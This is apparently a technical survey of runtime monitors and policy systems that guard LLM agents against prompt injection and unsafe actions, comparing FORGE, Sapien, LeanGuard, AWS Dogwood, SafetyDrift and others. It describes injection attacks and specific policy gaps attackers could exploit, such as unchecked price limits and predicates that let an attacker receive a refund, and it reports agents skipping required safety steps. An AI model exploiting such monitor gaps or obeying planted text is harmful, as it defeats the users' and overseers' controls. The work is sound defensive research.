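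The provenance policy examines individual arguments. An agent that has read untrusted text may still send a message if the user asked for that kind of action and the destination comes from the user's request or another trusted source. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the monitor identifies that file from the file listing and compares it with the agent's choice.

The table gives the results with a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. The tool filter, another AgentDojo defence, uses a language model to read the user's request and choose which tools to permit.

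| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that took effect | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.93 s |
| With tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.40 s |
| With FIDES policy in FORGE | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% | 10.18 s |
| With provenance policy in FORGE | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% | 7.70 s |

AgentDojo's own scoring, which counts some attempted calls even when the monitor blocks them, gives attack success rates of 0.6 per cent for the FIDES policy and 0.9 per cent for the provenance policy. On either measure, the difference is too small to favour one policy. All the attacks that took effect under the two policies came from a travel task in which the attacker planted text to make the agent recommend a particular hotel in its final answer, which a monitor that checks only tool calls can't block.

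The claim about security therefore holds for this test, but the comparison of completed tasks is less fair. Palumbo and colleagues ran the FIDES policy on AgentDojo's standard agent, without FIDES's own planner, which hides untrusted results to avoid losing so many tasks. The result is good evidence that rules about arguments are less restrictive than rules about the whole context, but it doesn't compare FORGE with the complete FIDES system. The 8 per cent gain that Costa and colleagues measured with GPT-4o would close only part of the gap, though the two experiments differ too much to combine their figures with confidence.

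The two policies also permit different things. Under the provenance rules that Palumbo and colleagues publish, the monitor would allow the leak in the vendor example because the user asked for an email and named its recipient. The attacks they discuss in detail, such as inviting a stranger to a workspace or booking an expensive hotel, don't test for this kind of leak. Some of the extra completed tasks may therefore come from accepting a risk that the FIDES policy rules out.

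In the travel tasks, the provenance policy also didn't check the user's price limit. In three runs without the repeated request, this let an attacker get the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the dates the user wanted. A determined attacker would look for gaps like this, and a test with one standard attack may not find them.

The tool filter is a useful comparison because it selects the permitted tools from the user's request and doesn't change the selection after later reads. With the filter, the agent completed 11 percentage points more of the harmless tasks than with the provenance policy, but more than ten times as many attacks took effect. On this benchmark, the history-dependent policy stopped most of the attacks that got past a simple list of permitted tools.

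### Which inputs influenced the model?

Much of the loss under the FIDES policy comes from assuming that everything in the context influenced the next call. The policy blocked at least one call in 287 of the 485 runs without an attack. The agent completed the task in only 10 of those 287.

In an ordinary program, a monitor can follow a value from one instruction to the next. A language model computes its output from the whole context, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which passages influenced it. Costa and colleagues therefore give each response the combined label of all the messages and tool descriptions that the model received. This is safe as long as the input labels are correct, but a single untrusted sentence causes everything the model writes afterwards to be labeled untrusted.

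Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method, by Siddiqui and colleagues, that identifies the messages that influenced a response and then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response can't copy text from the removed messages, so it may deserve a less restrictive label. But the choice of which messages to keep could depend on the removed ones, so they may still influence the response indirectly.

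Other systems estimate influence by experiment. Chinaei describes AgentSentry and CausalArmor, which rerun an agent with and without a suspicious input and compare what it does. This requires extra model calls and provides evidence of influence but not proof, because a model may behave differently in two runs for unrelated reasons. And if two planted passages would each cause the same call, removing only one doesn't prevent the call, so testing one passage at a time would miss both.

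FORGE's provenance policy checks that a payment goes to an account the user named, which doesn't require knowing why the model chose that account. This works when the right value appears in a trusted source or the monitor can calculate it. It doesn't help with the free text of an email, where the user has specified the purpose but not the words.

### Lifting a restriction

A company can reduce over-tainting by labelling data more finely. For example, a tool that returns a bank statement could mark the amounts as trusted and the payment references as untrusted, because anyone who sends money can write a reference. FIDES supports labels on individual fields. But the company has to trust whoever wrote the tool to label every field correctly, since one wrong label can let planted text through without warning.

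Isolated reading depends on keeping the two models separate, so the isolated model must have no tools, and software must enforce the format of its answers. Even then, the planner can't treat an answer as true, because planted text may have changed it. A policy that accepts yes-or-no answers must also limit how many it accepts, because many one-bit answers can together carry a longer message.

Sometimes restricted data needs to go out. Declassification removes a restriction on who may read data, and endorsement accepts untrusted data as trusted. A person can do either by approving a particular message. The company then relies on that person to read the message properly, and it should limit the approval to that one message.

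A fixed rule can also declassify data. For example, a monitor can enforce the integrity test without the confidentiality test, so that an agent may release secret data only if no untrusted data has influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues assume that such releases are intentional. If a user asks an agent to send procurement figures to an auditor and the agent has read nothing untrusted, the monitor allows the email. This rule places more trust in the model, which could misunderstand the request and send the wrong file even with no attacker involved.

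### Rules that depend on the meaning of a text

Datalog rules work with facts such as a recipient's name or the source of a file, so they can't detect whether an email reveals that someone is ill. This is a serious limitation for any company whose policies depend on what a message means, as privacy rules often do.

FORGE lets a rule call an outside function, which may be a classifier or another language model. In one demonstration, a manager's agent asks a personal agent whether its user, Alex, is free for a meeting. The first reply mentions medical appointments, a family dinner and stress about a failed pitch. A language model detects that the reply contains reasons as well as times, and a Datalog rule blocks it. The personal agent then rewrites the reply using only the rejected text and the explanation for the block. The new reply states when Alex is unavailable and when he is free, without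 giving reasons.

The rule is still deterministic once it has the classifier's answer, but the protection is only as reliable as that answer. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that it would be a privacy breach if the classifier missed a reference to a doctor's appointment, and they leave open the problem of how often the classifier errs under attack.

Controlling what an outside function reads can reduce the risk. In the AgentDojo policy, the function that checks whether the user asked for a deletion reads only the user's original request, so text planted in a tool result can't affect it. A privacy classifier lacks this protection because it must read the outgoing message, which a hijacked agent may have worded to get past it.

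## Rules about order, approval and running totals

An agent can make a harmful payment without reading anything untrusted or leaking a secret. It may pay before getting approval, pay the same invoice twice, or exceed a spending limit. Taint labels don't catch these mistakes because they record where data came from, not which steps the agent has completed. To catch them, a policy needs rules about the sequence of calls.

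### Five rules and the state they need

The table gives one rule of each common kind. The monitor blocks the call unless the condition holds.

| Kind of rule | Condition for allowing the call | State the monitor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Required earlier step | `deploy`: a test run has passed earlier in the session | one bit |
| Approval for one action | `pay(x, m)`: someone has approved `pay(x, m)`, and no `pay(x, m)` has followed that approval | the unused approvals, with payee and amount |
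| Match with an earlier result | `pay(x, m)`: an earlier lookup returned account x | the set of returned accounts |
| Spending cap | `pay(x, m)`: earlier payments + m ≤ 500 | the running total |
| Age limit | `book(f)`: the latest price lookup for flight f is at most 5 minutes old | the time of the latest lookup for each flight |

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) builds rules like these from three operators that depend only on what has happened so far. "Previous" means that a property held at the preceding relevant event, "once" means that a matching event has occurred, and "since" means that a condition has held continuously from some earlier event until now. The approval rule uses "since" to require that no payment has been made since the approval.

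A monitor can evaluate "p since q" without keeping a log. After each event, its new value is

new = q or (p and old),

where old is the value after the previous event. Here q is "this event is an approval" and p is "this event is not a payment". An approval makes the value true, unrelated events leave it unchanged, and a payment makes it false. One bit per approved payment is therefore enough, as in the earlier rule that let a trusted input approve the next `Send`.

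Time limits can require the monitor to store more than a running total. Suppose the cap is 500 dollars within any five minutes instead of 500 per session. One agent paid 300 dollars a minute ago and another paid 300 four minutes ago. Both totals are 300 now, but in two minutes the second agent's payment will no longer count, so only that agent may then pay 400. The monitor has to store the time and amount of each payment from the last five minutes, because payments drop out of the total at different times.

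### Requests, results and approvals

The rules in the table depend on what the monitor accepts as a test run, an approval or a payment. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* gives the example of a company whose tests must pass before an agent deploys its software. The rule it describes only requires the agent to have called the test tool earlier in the session. A test run that found ten failures would satisfy that rule, so the company would need one that also checks the result.

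AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* distinguishes three events for each tool. The monitor records a request when it authorises a call, a response when the tool returns successfully, and an error when the monitor denies the call or the tool fails. Choosing the wrong event can break a rule. For example, a rule that forbids a second transfer within a minute of the last one works if it checks for earlier responses. If it checks for requests instead, the monitor blocks every transfer, because each pending transfer matches its own request.

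The same document gives an example of a single-use approval, in which a balance lookup stands in for the approval. The monitor permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the latest lookup. This stops the agent from using one approval for two transfers in a row. But the rule doesn't compare the approval with the payee or the amount, so one approval covers a transfer of any size to any account. Two transfers requested at the same moment also both pass, as they did under the earlier cap that counted only completed transfers.

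LeanGuard closes both gaps. Each confirmation covers one exact proposal and one version of the underlying records, so it lapses if the customer's order changes. The monitor records an authorised call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a single-use action while its outcome is unknown. Text in a tool result never counts as confirmation. In one of the paper's examples, planted text leads a retail agent to try to put a price difference on an attacker's gift card, and the monitor blocks the call because the customer hasn't confirmed it and the card isn't on the account.

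Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench with five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It blocked 1,702 calls. Of these, 338 would have changed something without the customer's confirmation, and 411 were made without a required earlier step, such as identifying the customer. LeanGuard blocked 164 of those 411 solely because of two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's own policy. The total of 1,702 overstates the harm prevented, because it includes malformed requests and repeated attempts. When the same models ran without LeanGuard, at least 33 forbidden calls took effect.

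The agents completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without the monitor, 68.9 per cent with it, and 70.9 per cent when the monitor's refusals named the broken rule and gave a hint. These are small models, so larger ones may skip fewer steps and recover from refusals more easily.

LeanGuard can also search for a similar call that the policy would permit. If an agent has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and asks to spend 70 more, LeanGuard can propose 40 instead. The search found a permitted alternative for 88 of 252 recorded calls that had failed because of their arguments. The monitor doesn't use the search during a session yet. A smaller payment also helps only if the task allows one.

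### Sapien: a policy for each request

LeanGuard's rules are the same for every customer. A general-purpose assistant needs different rules for each request. Sapien, the system that Tiffany and colleagues built at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, writes a new policy for each task. It works as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to do something.
2. A language model, the policy generator, reads the request and the documentation of the tools. It drafts a policy, checks the draft against a list of common mistakes and writes a final version.
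3. Sapien compiles the policy into an automaton.
4. Before each tool call, Sapien checks whether the automaton permits the call. If it doesn't, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.
5. After each permitted call, Sapien stores the result where the policy requires it and moves the automaton forward.

At step 2, the generator receives no emails, web pages or other data from the session, so an attacker can't influence the policy by planting text in an email. The generator may still misinterpret the request.

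A policy is a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of permitted sequences. It can require one call after another, offer a choice, allow repetition, or let two subtasks proceed side by side in any order. For the earlier request to refund whoever sent money last week, it could read:

```
list_transactions@tx .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(sent_last_week),
           amount=PREDICATE(received_last_week))
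```

The dot means "then", and `@tx` stores the completed call and its result under the name `tx`. The generator also writes the two predicates, which are short Python functions that compare the recipient and the amount with the stored transactions.

Suppose Ann sent the user 40 dollars last week. At the start, the automaton permits only `list_transactions`, so a hijacked agent can't pay anyone. Once the list has arrived, the automaton permits a payment of 40 dollars to Ann. After that payment it permits nothing more, so the agent can't pay Ann twice. This policy requires an earlier step, matches the payment to an earlier result and limits the agent to one payment.

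If several people sent money that week, separate predicates would accept one sender's name with another sender's amount, because each predicate receives only one argument. An attacker who had sent the user a dollar could then receive the 40 dollars that Ann had sent. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that when several targets fit the user's description, Sapien permits all of them.

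### Keeping track of several possibilities

In the refund example, Sapien can always determine which part of the policy the agent has reached, but it may not be able to when two subtasks are side by side. Suppose the user wants the agent to forward an invoice from Acme to the accounts department and to answer a question from Bob. Each subtask starts with searching the inbox, and the policy doesn't fix the search terms. When the agent searches for "Bob", the call therefore fits the first step of either subtask.

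Sapien therefore keeps a set of active configurations, each of which pairs a position in the automaton with the values stored on the way there. After the search for "Bob", there are two configurations, one for each subtask that the search might belong to. After the agent searches for "Acme", both configurations have the same position, with both searches done, but they assign the two results to the subtasks in opposite ways.

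When the agent asks to forward a message, Sapien checks the request against both configurations. Only one has the Acme invoice stored for the forwarding task, so Sapien permits the call and discards the other configuration. The reply must then go to a message from the remaining search. Sapien could not have checked the message if it had kept only the position, and it might have blocked a legitimate call if it had guessed which subtask the first search belonged to.

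Some requests don't contain enough information for a complete policy. If a user asks the agent to do the tasks on an online to-do list, those tasks aren't available to the generator when it first writes the policy. It can leave a hole, which Sapien fills by running the generator again once the agent has fetched the list. Planted text on the page can then shape the new part of the policy. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the instructions to the page, so anyone who can edit it could simply add a malicious task.

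A policy may also depend on a judgement about meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. Sapien can send a yes-or-no question to a language model, with only the text needed to answer it. An attacker may be able to fool this model, but its answer can only restrict the policy further, so it can't permit a different tool or recipient.

### What Sapien's test measured

Most tests of prompt injection run an agent and count how often an attack succeeds, so their results depend on the model's resistance as well as on the policy. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker controls the agent completely, fools every yes-or-no check, and gains unlimited permissions from any hole filled with untrusted data. For each attack, they asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal.

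They paired AgentDojo's tasks with its attacker goals, which gave 949 attacks. They also wrote 212 attacks for Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools. To decide the cases, they checked whether the policy forbade a tool the attack needed, replayed known attacks, and had a language model search for a way to carry out the attack within the policy. They settled the rest by hand.

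The comparison was with a tool allowlist, which a model also generates from the user's request. The allowlist permits or forbids each tool for the whole task.

| | No policy | Tool allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks blocked, four models | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon attacks blocked, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| AgentDojo tasks lost, out of 97 | none | 0–2 | 1–5 |
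| Average time per Toolathlon task, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The gap is larger on Toolathlon because its attacks mostly misuse tools that the user's task needs, which an allowlist has to permit. Sapien also reduced task completion only slightly there. On a subset of 20 tasks with four models, agents completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy.

The allowlist lacks both memory and limits on arguments, so these results don't measure the value of memory alone. If the user asks the agent to email Alice, a policy can fix Alice's address in advance, and a memoryless check can enforce that. Only some of Sapien's limits, such as the payee in the refund task, depend on what the agent has found out. Tiffany and colleagues didn't test a version with fixed limits on arguments and no stored results, so we don't know how much of the gap it would close. Another difference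 is that Sapien's policy generator revises its first draft and the allowlist's doesn't.

More memory would not stop most of the attacks Sapien let through. On AgentDojo, 82.1 per cent of them depended on the meaning of a text, usually one the agent wrote, such as a message or its final answer. A single attacker goal, making the agent output a certain sentence without any tool call, accounted for 36 per cent. Most of the others used read-only tools the policy had left unrestricted, for example to visit an address the attacker had chosen.

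Sapien's figures can't be compared with FORGE's AgentDojo results, because those come from one standard attack on a real agent, which often ignored it.

### Why Sapien blocks legitimate calls

The generator writes its policy before anyone has looked at the data, and many wrong blocks come from wrong assumptions about what the data contains. In one task, the user named the "London Luxury Hotel" but the database stored "London Luxury", so a predicate that compared the two names failed. In another, a yes-or-no check rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the bank's records listed it as a single payment. Some policies left out a read tool that the agent later needed.

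A wrong block matters more when the agent has no other way to do the task. On Toolathlon with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien blocked about two calls per task, and the agent got past 84 per cent of the blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked 54 calls in 388 runs, but the agent made a permitted call after only 17 of them. Most of these blocks stopped the step that completed the task, such as changing a scheduled payment, and the agent had no alternative.

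Sapien's main drawback is the time it adds. Writing the policy took 148 seconds on average for a Toolathlon task and between 43 and 100 seconds for an AgentDojo task, depending on the model. Filling a hole took another 74 to 196 seconds. The fixed checks took less than a millisecond per call. An AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds on average with Sapien and 12 to 62 seconds without a policy, a delay many users would notice in a short task. The relative delay was smaller on Toolathlon, at about 24 per cent, partly because agents needed fewer steps when they could see the policy. In tasks that agents completed both with and without Sapien, they queried the model 19.9 per cent less often with it.

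### Progent: rewriting the rules after each result

Progent, an earlier system by Shi, He and colleagues, can change its rules during a session, but it has no rules about sequences of tool calls. According to Tiffany and colleagues, each rule constrains a single call. A company can fix the rules for an agent or have a language model generate them from the user's request. If a model generates them, Progent gives each tool result to a model, which decides whether to rewrite the rules.

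For the refund, the rules might at first permit only `list_transactions`. After the list arrives, the model could add a rule that permits a payment of 40 dollars to Ann. Checking that payment requires only the call and the current rules, so the check is Markovian relative to the rules. The history still affects the verdict, because the model used it to write the rules.

Progent's approach is more flexible than fixing the conditions at the start, because the model can correct a rule if, for example, the hotel's name turns out to be stored differently. But to do so the model has to read tool results, which may contain planted instructions. A payment reference written by an attacker could lead it to add the attacker's account. In Sapien, the same text could change the data that a predicate examines but not the predicate itself, unless the user's request delegated part of the task to that text.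 Progent also needs an extra model call after every tool result.

Tiffany and colleagues didn't include Progent in their tests, so their results don't show which system blocks more attacks or completes more tasks.

### Temporal policies in Amazon's AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, has a gateway that intercepts tool calls. On 3 March, AWS announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) that companies could attach policies to this gateway and write them in ordinary language, which would be automatically converted to Cedar. Cedar alone couldn't express the rules in the table above. In June, *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* still listed required sequences as future work.

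AWS added such rules later in the year with Dogwood. Any valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, so a company can keep its existing rules and add conditions on earlier events. These conditions can require that a matching event occurred within some period, that a condition has held since an event, or that a count or sum stays under a limit. A rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it.

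One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the last hour. A company using this rule must also permit the lookup. Otherwise the agent could never make a transfer, because the gateway records a response only when a call is permitted and succeeds.

AWS also warns that its `count` function counts events, not people, so the same manager could give both of the approvals a company requires. In another example, the policy treats the gateway's own refusals as part of the history and forbids transfers for three minutes after the gateway denies a balance lookup.

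AWS bases each decision on the history of one session and one principal, the authenticated identity that makes the requests, so two users who supply the same session identifier have separate histories. On a gateway without authentication, everyone who supplies the same identifier shares one history, and one person's transfers count against another's limit. AWS describes temporal policies on such gateways as advisory only.

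Companies choose how much activity a session covers. AWS recommends a new session for each conversation. A company that wants a daily spending limit can give each user one lasting session, but unrelated tasks then share the same limit. If every request starts a new session, the temporal rules have no effect because there is no history to check.

AWS also limits each condition to a lookback window of at most 24 hours and each policy to three temporal operators. When a company adds or changes a temporal policy, the service ends all active sessions, because their histories no longer match the rules. An agent in the middle of a task must start again with an empty history, so it needs new approvals and its running totals return to zero.

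Before enforcing a policy, a company can run it in log-only mode, which records what the policy would decide without blocking anything. The company can then find rules that would stop legitimate work, though it can't see how an agent would react to a refusal.

InfoQ reports that the published interpreter, which companies would use to run Dogwood themselves, is meant for exploring and testing the language, not for production. InfoQ also reports that the time to evaluate a rule can depend on the length of the event log.

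Rules about events also can't easily follow data through several copies. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file and uploads the file again with an identical command. A rule about events can forbid an upload after a copy from the inventory, but the agent might copy the inventory to a temporary file first, and then copy that file to the report. The policy has to describe each extra step, so it covers only a fixed number of them. Banning all uploads after any use of the inventory would stop every such leak, but it would also block harmless uploads of other files. Tether instead labels each file and passes the label on with every copy, so one rule covers a chain of copies of any length.

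### Duties to act later

Like security automata, these systems can all block a step but can't make an agent take one. Tiffany and colleagues note that if planted text persuades an agent to abandon its task, Sapien does nothing because there is no unauthorised call. According to InfoQ, rules about what must eventually happen are on Dogwood's roadmap but not yet in the language.

An agent can cause harm without making a forbidden call if it omits a required safety step. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such an omitted step an unfulfilled obligation. In the paper's example, an agent legitimately uses a secret key and then fails to remove it, leaving the key exposed.

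To estimate how common these are, they examined agent-written programs that worked as requested in SusVibes, a secure-programming benchmark. With GLM-5.3, 56.92 per cent of these runs had an unfulfilled obligation, 30.00 per cent had a forbidden action, and some had both. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60 and 33.52 per cent.

The definition is broad, however. In one case, an agent added a "remember me" feature to a website without making the server reject expired logins. Feng and colleagues count that check as an obligation, but another reviewer might call the code insecure. A language model also assigned the labels in this part of the study. The percentages are therefore better evidence about insecure code than about duties such as telling a customer about a refund.

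A monitor can enforce some duties if it treats the end of the session as one more event. Suppose an agent decrypts a customer backup into a temporary file. The monitor adds "delete this file" to a list of open duties and removes it when the agent deletes the file. The rule is then

allow `finish` only if the list of open duties is empty.

This is a rule about order, and its state is the list. The rule doesn't help if the agent crashes or never tries to finish, so the monitor would then have to delete the file itself, as an edit automaton could. Somebody also has to specify in advance which events create a duty and which discharge it.

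Where nobody has done that, a language model can read the session and look for missing steps. Feng and colleagues tested 14 models on 240 real runs, half of which had unfulfilled obligations. Among existing models, Claude Opus 4.8 found the largest share of obligations, 48.97 per cent, and none gave a complete and correct list in more than 10 per cent of the runs that had obligations.

The models did worse when an obligation arose early in the session. Five of them found an average of 42.82 per cent of obligations when at most four actions followed the earliest one, and 25.48 per cent when more than sixteen did. A monitor that keeps an explicit list of obligations avoids this problem, because each entry stays on the list however many calls follow.

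Feng and colleagues then trained a small model, ObligationGuard, on 40,000 synthetic examples. It found 57.52 per cent of the obligations and gave a complete and correct list in 21.67 per cent of the runs that had obligations. They tested it with an agent on 186 SusVibes tasks. When the agent first tried to finish, it received ObligationGuard's list of missing steps and could continue. The share of tasks with a working and secure result rose from 6.5 to 15.1 per cent. Asking the agent to recheck its own work raised that share only to 8.1 per cent.

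In that experiment, the agent received the list at most once, as advice, and could finish without acting on it. Requiring the agent to complete every listed step would be riskier, because ObligationGuard reported missing steps in 13 of the 120 runs that had none. A monitor that enforced the list would wrongly delay about one in nine of these runs.

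## Estimating risk from the course of the session

Like ObligationGuard, a monitor can assess the session as a whole instead of applying a fixed rule. Before each call, it can estimate the probability that the session will lead to harm, or use a language model to check whether the pending call is acceptable.

### SafetyDrift: a chain of risk levels

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, predict violations with a Markov chain. Their monitor summarises the session in three values:

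- Data exposure is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, on a five-step scale from none to credentials.
- Tool escalation is the strongest capability the agent has used: reading, writing files, running code or using the network.
- Reversibility records whether someone could undo the agent's actions fully, partly or not at all.

The first two values never fall. The three values have 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations, and twelve ordered rules assign each one to a risk level: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Access to sensitive data alone makes a session mild. The session counts as violated when the agent takes an irreversible action after accessing sensitive data and using the network. In the vendor example, opening the procurement file would raise the session from safe to mild, and sending the email would make it violated. The session with the public price list would stay safe.

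The transition matrix P gives the probability of moving from each level to each other level in one step. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated it from 2,375 steps in recorded runs:

| Present level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
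| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

The last column of Pʰ, the product of h copies of P, contains the probability of a violation within h steps, because a violated session stays violated.

A chain with three levels (safe, exposed and violated) shows the calculation. Let its matrix be

```
      0.7  0.3  0
P  =  0    0.8  0.2
      0    0    1
```

A safe session can reach a violation in two steps only by passing through the exposed state, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The probability that it is in the exposed state after two steps is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45, so the probability of a violation within three steps is 0.06 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.15. For a session that is already exposed, the probability of a violation within three steps is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. A monitor with a threshold of 40 per cent for this probability would let the safe session continue and intervene as soon as the agent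 became exposed.

### Why the chain always ends in a violation

Dhodapkar and Pishori report that every agent will eventually commit a violation if nobody supervises it. This follows from how they built their Markov chain. It has no state for finishing the task, and every level has a path to "violated", so a session that runs forever must end up there.

If an exposed agent in the small example finishes safely with probability 0.2 at each step, commits a violation with probability 0.2 and otherwise continues, half of all exposed sessions end safely. In the study, 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish, and they recommend forecasts over a limited number of steps. These forecasts have a milder form of the same problem, because a five-step forecast assumes that the agent will take five more steps and so overstates the risk for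 an agent that is about to finish.

### Results, and a simpler explanation for them

The 357 runs came from an agent built on Claude Sonnet, working on 40 simulated tasks in four categories. Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate matrix for each category on 285 runs and tested the monitor on the other 72. They compared it with a keyword rule and with Claude Haiku, a smaller model, judging each step:

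| Check | Violating runs caught (of 38) | Safe runs with a false alarm (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Model judging single steps | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Same model with three steps of context | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift warned 3.7 steps before the violation on average. The extra context led the judging model to catch two more violations but also to raise three more false alarms. These differences are too small to support the paper's suggestion that context makes such a model raise more alarms without making it more accurate.

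The way the runs were labelled favours SafetyDrift in the comparison. The labels depend mainly on the tool and the sensitivity of the files, so an email sent after the agent has opened a sensitive file can count as a violation even if the agent removed everything sensitive from the text. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge this. A judge that correctly recognised such an email as harmless would score lower for it.

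A simple alternative to forecasting is for the monitor to apply the same rules to the pending call and block it if the new level would be "violated". This should catch nearly every labelled violation, because the labels come from those rules. The forecast's main contribution is therefore advance warning.

Most of the monitor's accuracy may come from knowing the type of task. The violations were very unevenly distributed:

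| Category | Runs | With a violation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |

Flagging every run in the first two categories would catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8 per cent) and wrongly flag 20 of 171 safe runs (11.7 per cent). This check is memoryless because it uses only the category, which is known from the task description, and ignores everything the agent does.

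These figures cover all 357 runs, not just the test set, but Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the proportions of categories and violations about equal when they split the runs. The category check should therefore catch about 36 of the 38 violations in the test set and wrongly flag about 4 of the 34 safe runs, which would match SafetyDrift's results. The paper doesn't break the test set down by category or include a category-only baseline, so it's not certain that the two checks would flag the same runs.

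There is good reason to expect a large overlap, though. At the thresholds with the best trade-off, about 0.4 to 0.5, the monitor would flag nearly all data-handling tasks, where the five-step risk was between 56 and 67 per cent from every level, and almost no tasks in the two technical categories, where it was below 5 per cent from any level.

The results therefore don't establish that following the session improves on knowing the task. A better test would check whether the monitor can separate harmful from harmless runs within data handling, but the test set has only about four harmless runs of that kind. Runs of the same 40 tasks could also appear in both the training and test sets, so the test doesn't measure performance on new tasks.

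### Testing the Markov assumption

SafetyDrift assumes that the next risk level depends only on the current one. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested this by predicting the next level from the last one, two or three levels. Accuracy rose from 75.3 per cent with one level to 81.6 per cent with two and 83.6 per cent with three, and a statistical test rejected the assumption (p < 0.001).

The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because in every row of the matrix the most likely next level is the current one. A first-order model that uses this matrix therefore always predicts no change. The longer histories improve on that.

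One likely reason is that earlier levels contain clues about the kind of task. When all task categories are pooled, the chance of a violation within five steps is 46.3 per cent from "mild" but only 29.5 per cent from "critical". This reversal occurs partly because mild levels are especially common in communication tasks, which always ended in a violation. The risk level alone therefore does not summarise the history sufficiently, and SafetyDrift adds the task category to recover some of the missing information.

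A second-order version of the monitor had the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first-order one. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that the extra memory has no practical benefit at their chosen threshold. That may be true on this test set, but if the category decides most verdicts, better predictions of the next level would hardly change them. The result could differ for tasks whose risk varies more within each category.

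### Chains for particular tasks

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; earlier called Pro2Guard) learns a Markov chain from facts that experts choose for each kind of task. For a household robot, the facts might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for longer than the permitted time. With the last fact, the designer includes some history in the state. For traffic rules with deadlines, *ProbGuard* combines the chain with an automaton that counts down the remaining time.

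The monitor estimates the probability that the session will stay safe and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. It can stop the agent or send it a warning and let it reconsider. Wang and colleagues tested both with a household agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
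| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Warnings allowed far more of the work, but they work only if the agent responds sensibly, and a hijacked agent might not.

The same method also warned of traffic violations and collisions in a driving simulator whose software was not a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, warnings came up to 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms on safe runs. The false-alarm rate rose to 75 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 and 100 per cent at 0.7, the threshold that gave the longest warning, 38.66 seconds.

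Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. Their formal guarantee, an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, would require between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving and between 530 and 100,000 for the household tasks. The guarantee would cover only errors in estimating the chain. The forecast also assumes that the chosen facts include everything that affects future behaviour. Wang and colleagues name this Markov assumption as a primary threat to their results, and if it is false, more runs won't fix the forecast.

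*DreamGuard* (2026) replaces the hand-built state with a learned one. A neural network updates an internal summary at each step and produces two scores, one for the immediate hazard and one for the risk of the session so far. The designer doesn't have to choose in advance which facts to track, but it is harder to check whether the summary keeps the ones that matter.

### When to act on a warning

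An early warning is useful only if it doesn't stop legitimate work. In an example from *StepSafe* (2026), an agent reads personal data for an authorised report. A monitor that intervened when the agent read the data would block the report.

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can intervene at the right time. It gave 16 models the growing history of 1,139 simulated sessions, each of which led to harm. The right time to stop was after the first sign of risk and before the step that would make the harm irreversible. The best model, GPT-4o, stopped in this window and named the right type of risk in 40.74 per cent of sessions. On average, the models stopped too early in 46.6 per cent of sessions and too late in only 0.4 per cent.

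Many of the smaller models seemed to react to alarming words, because their performance largely collapsed when the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones. Newer models may do better, since many of those tested are now old. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports that models were poor at predicting an openly unethical action when they saw only the steps before it, and that their estimates of its likelihood differed from people's.

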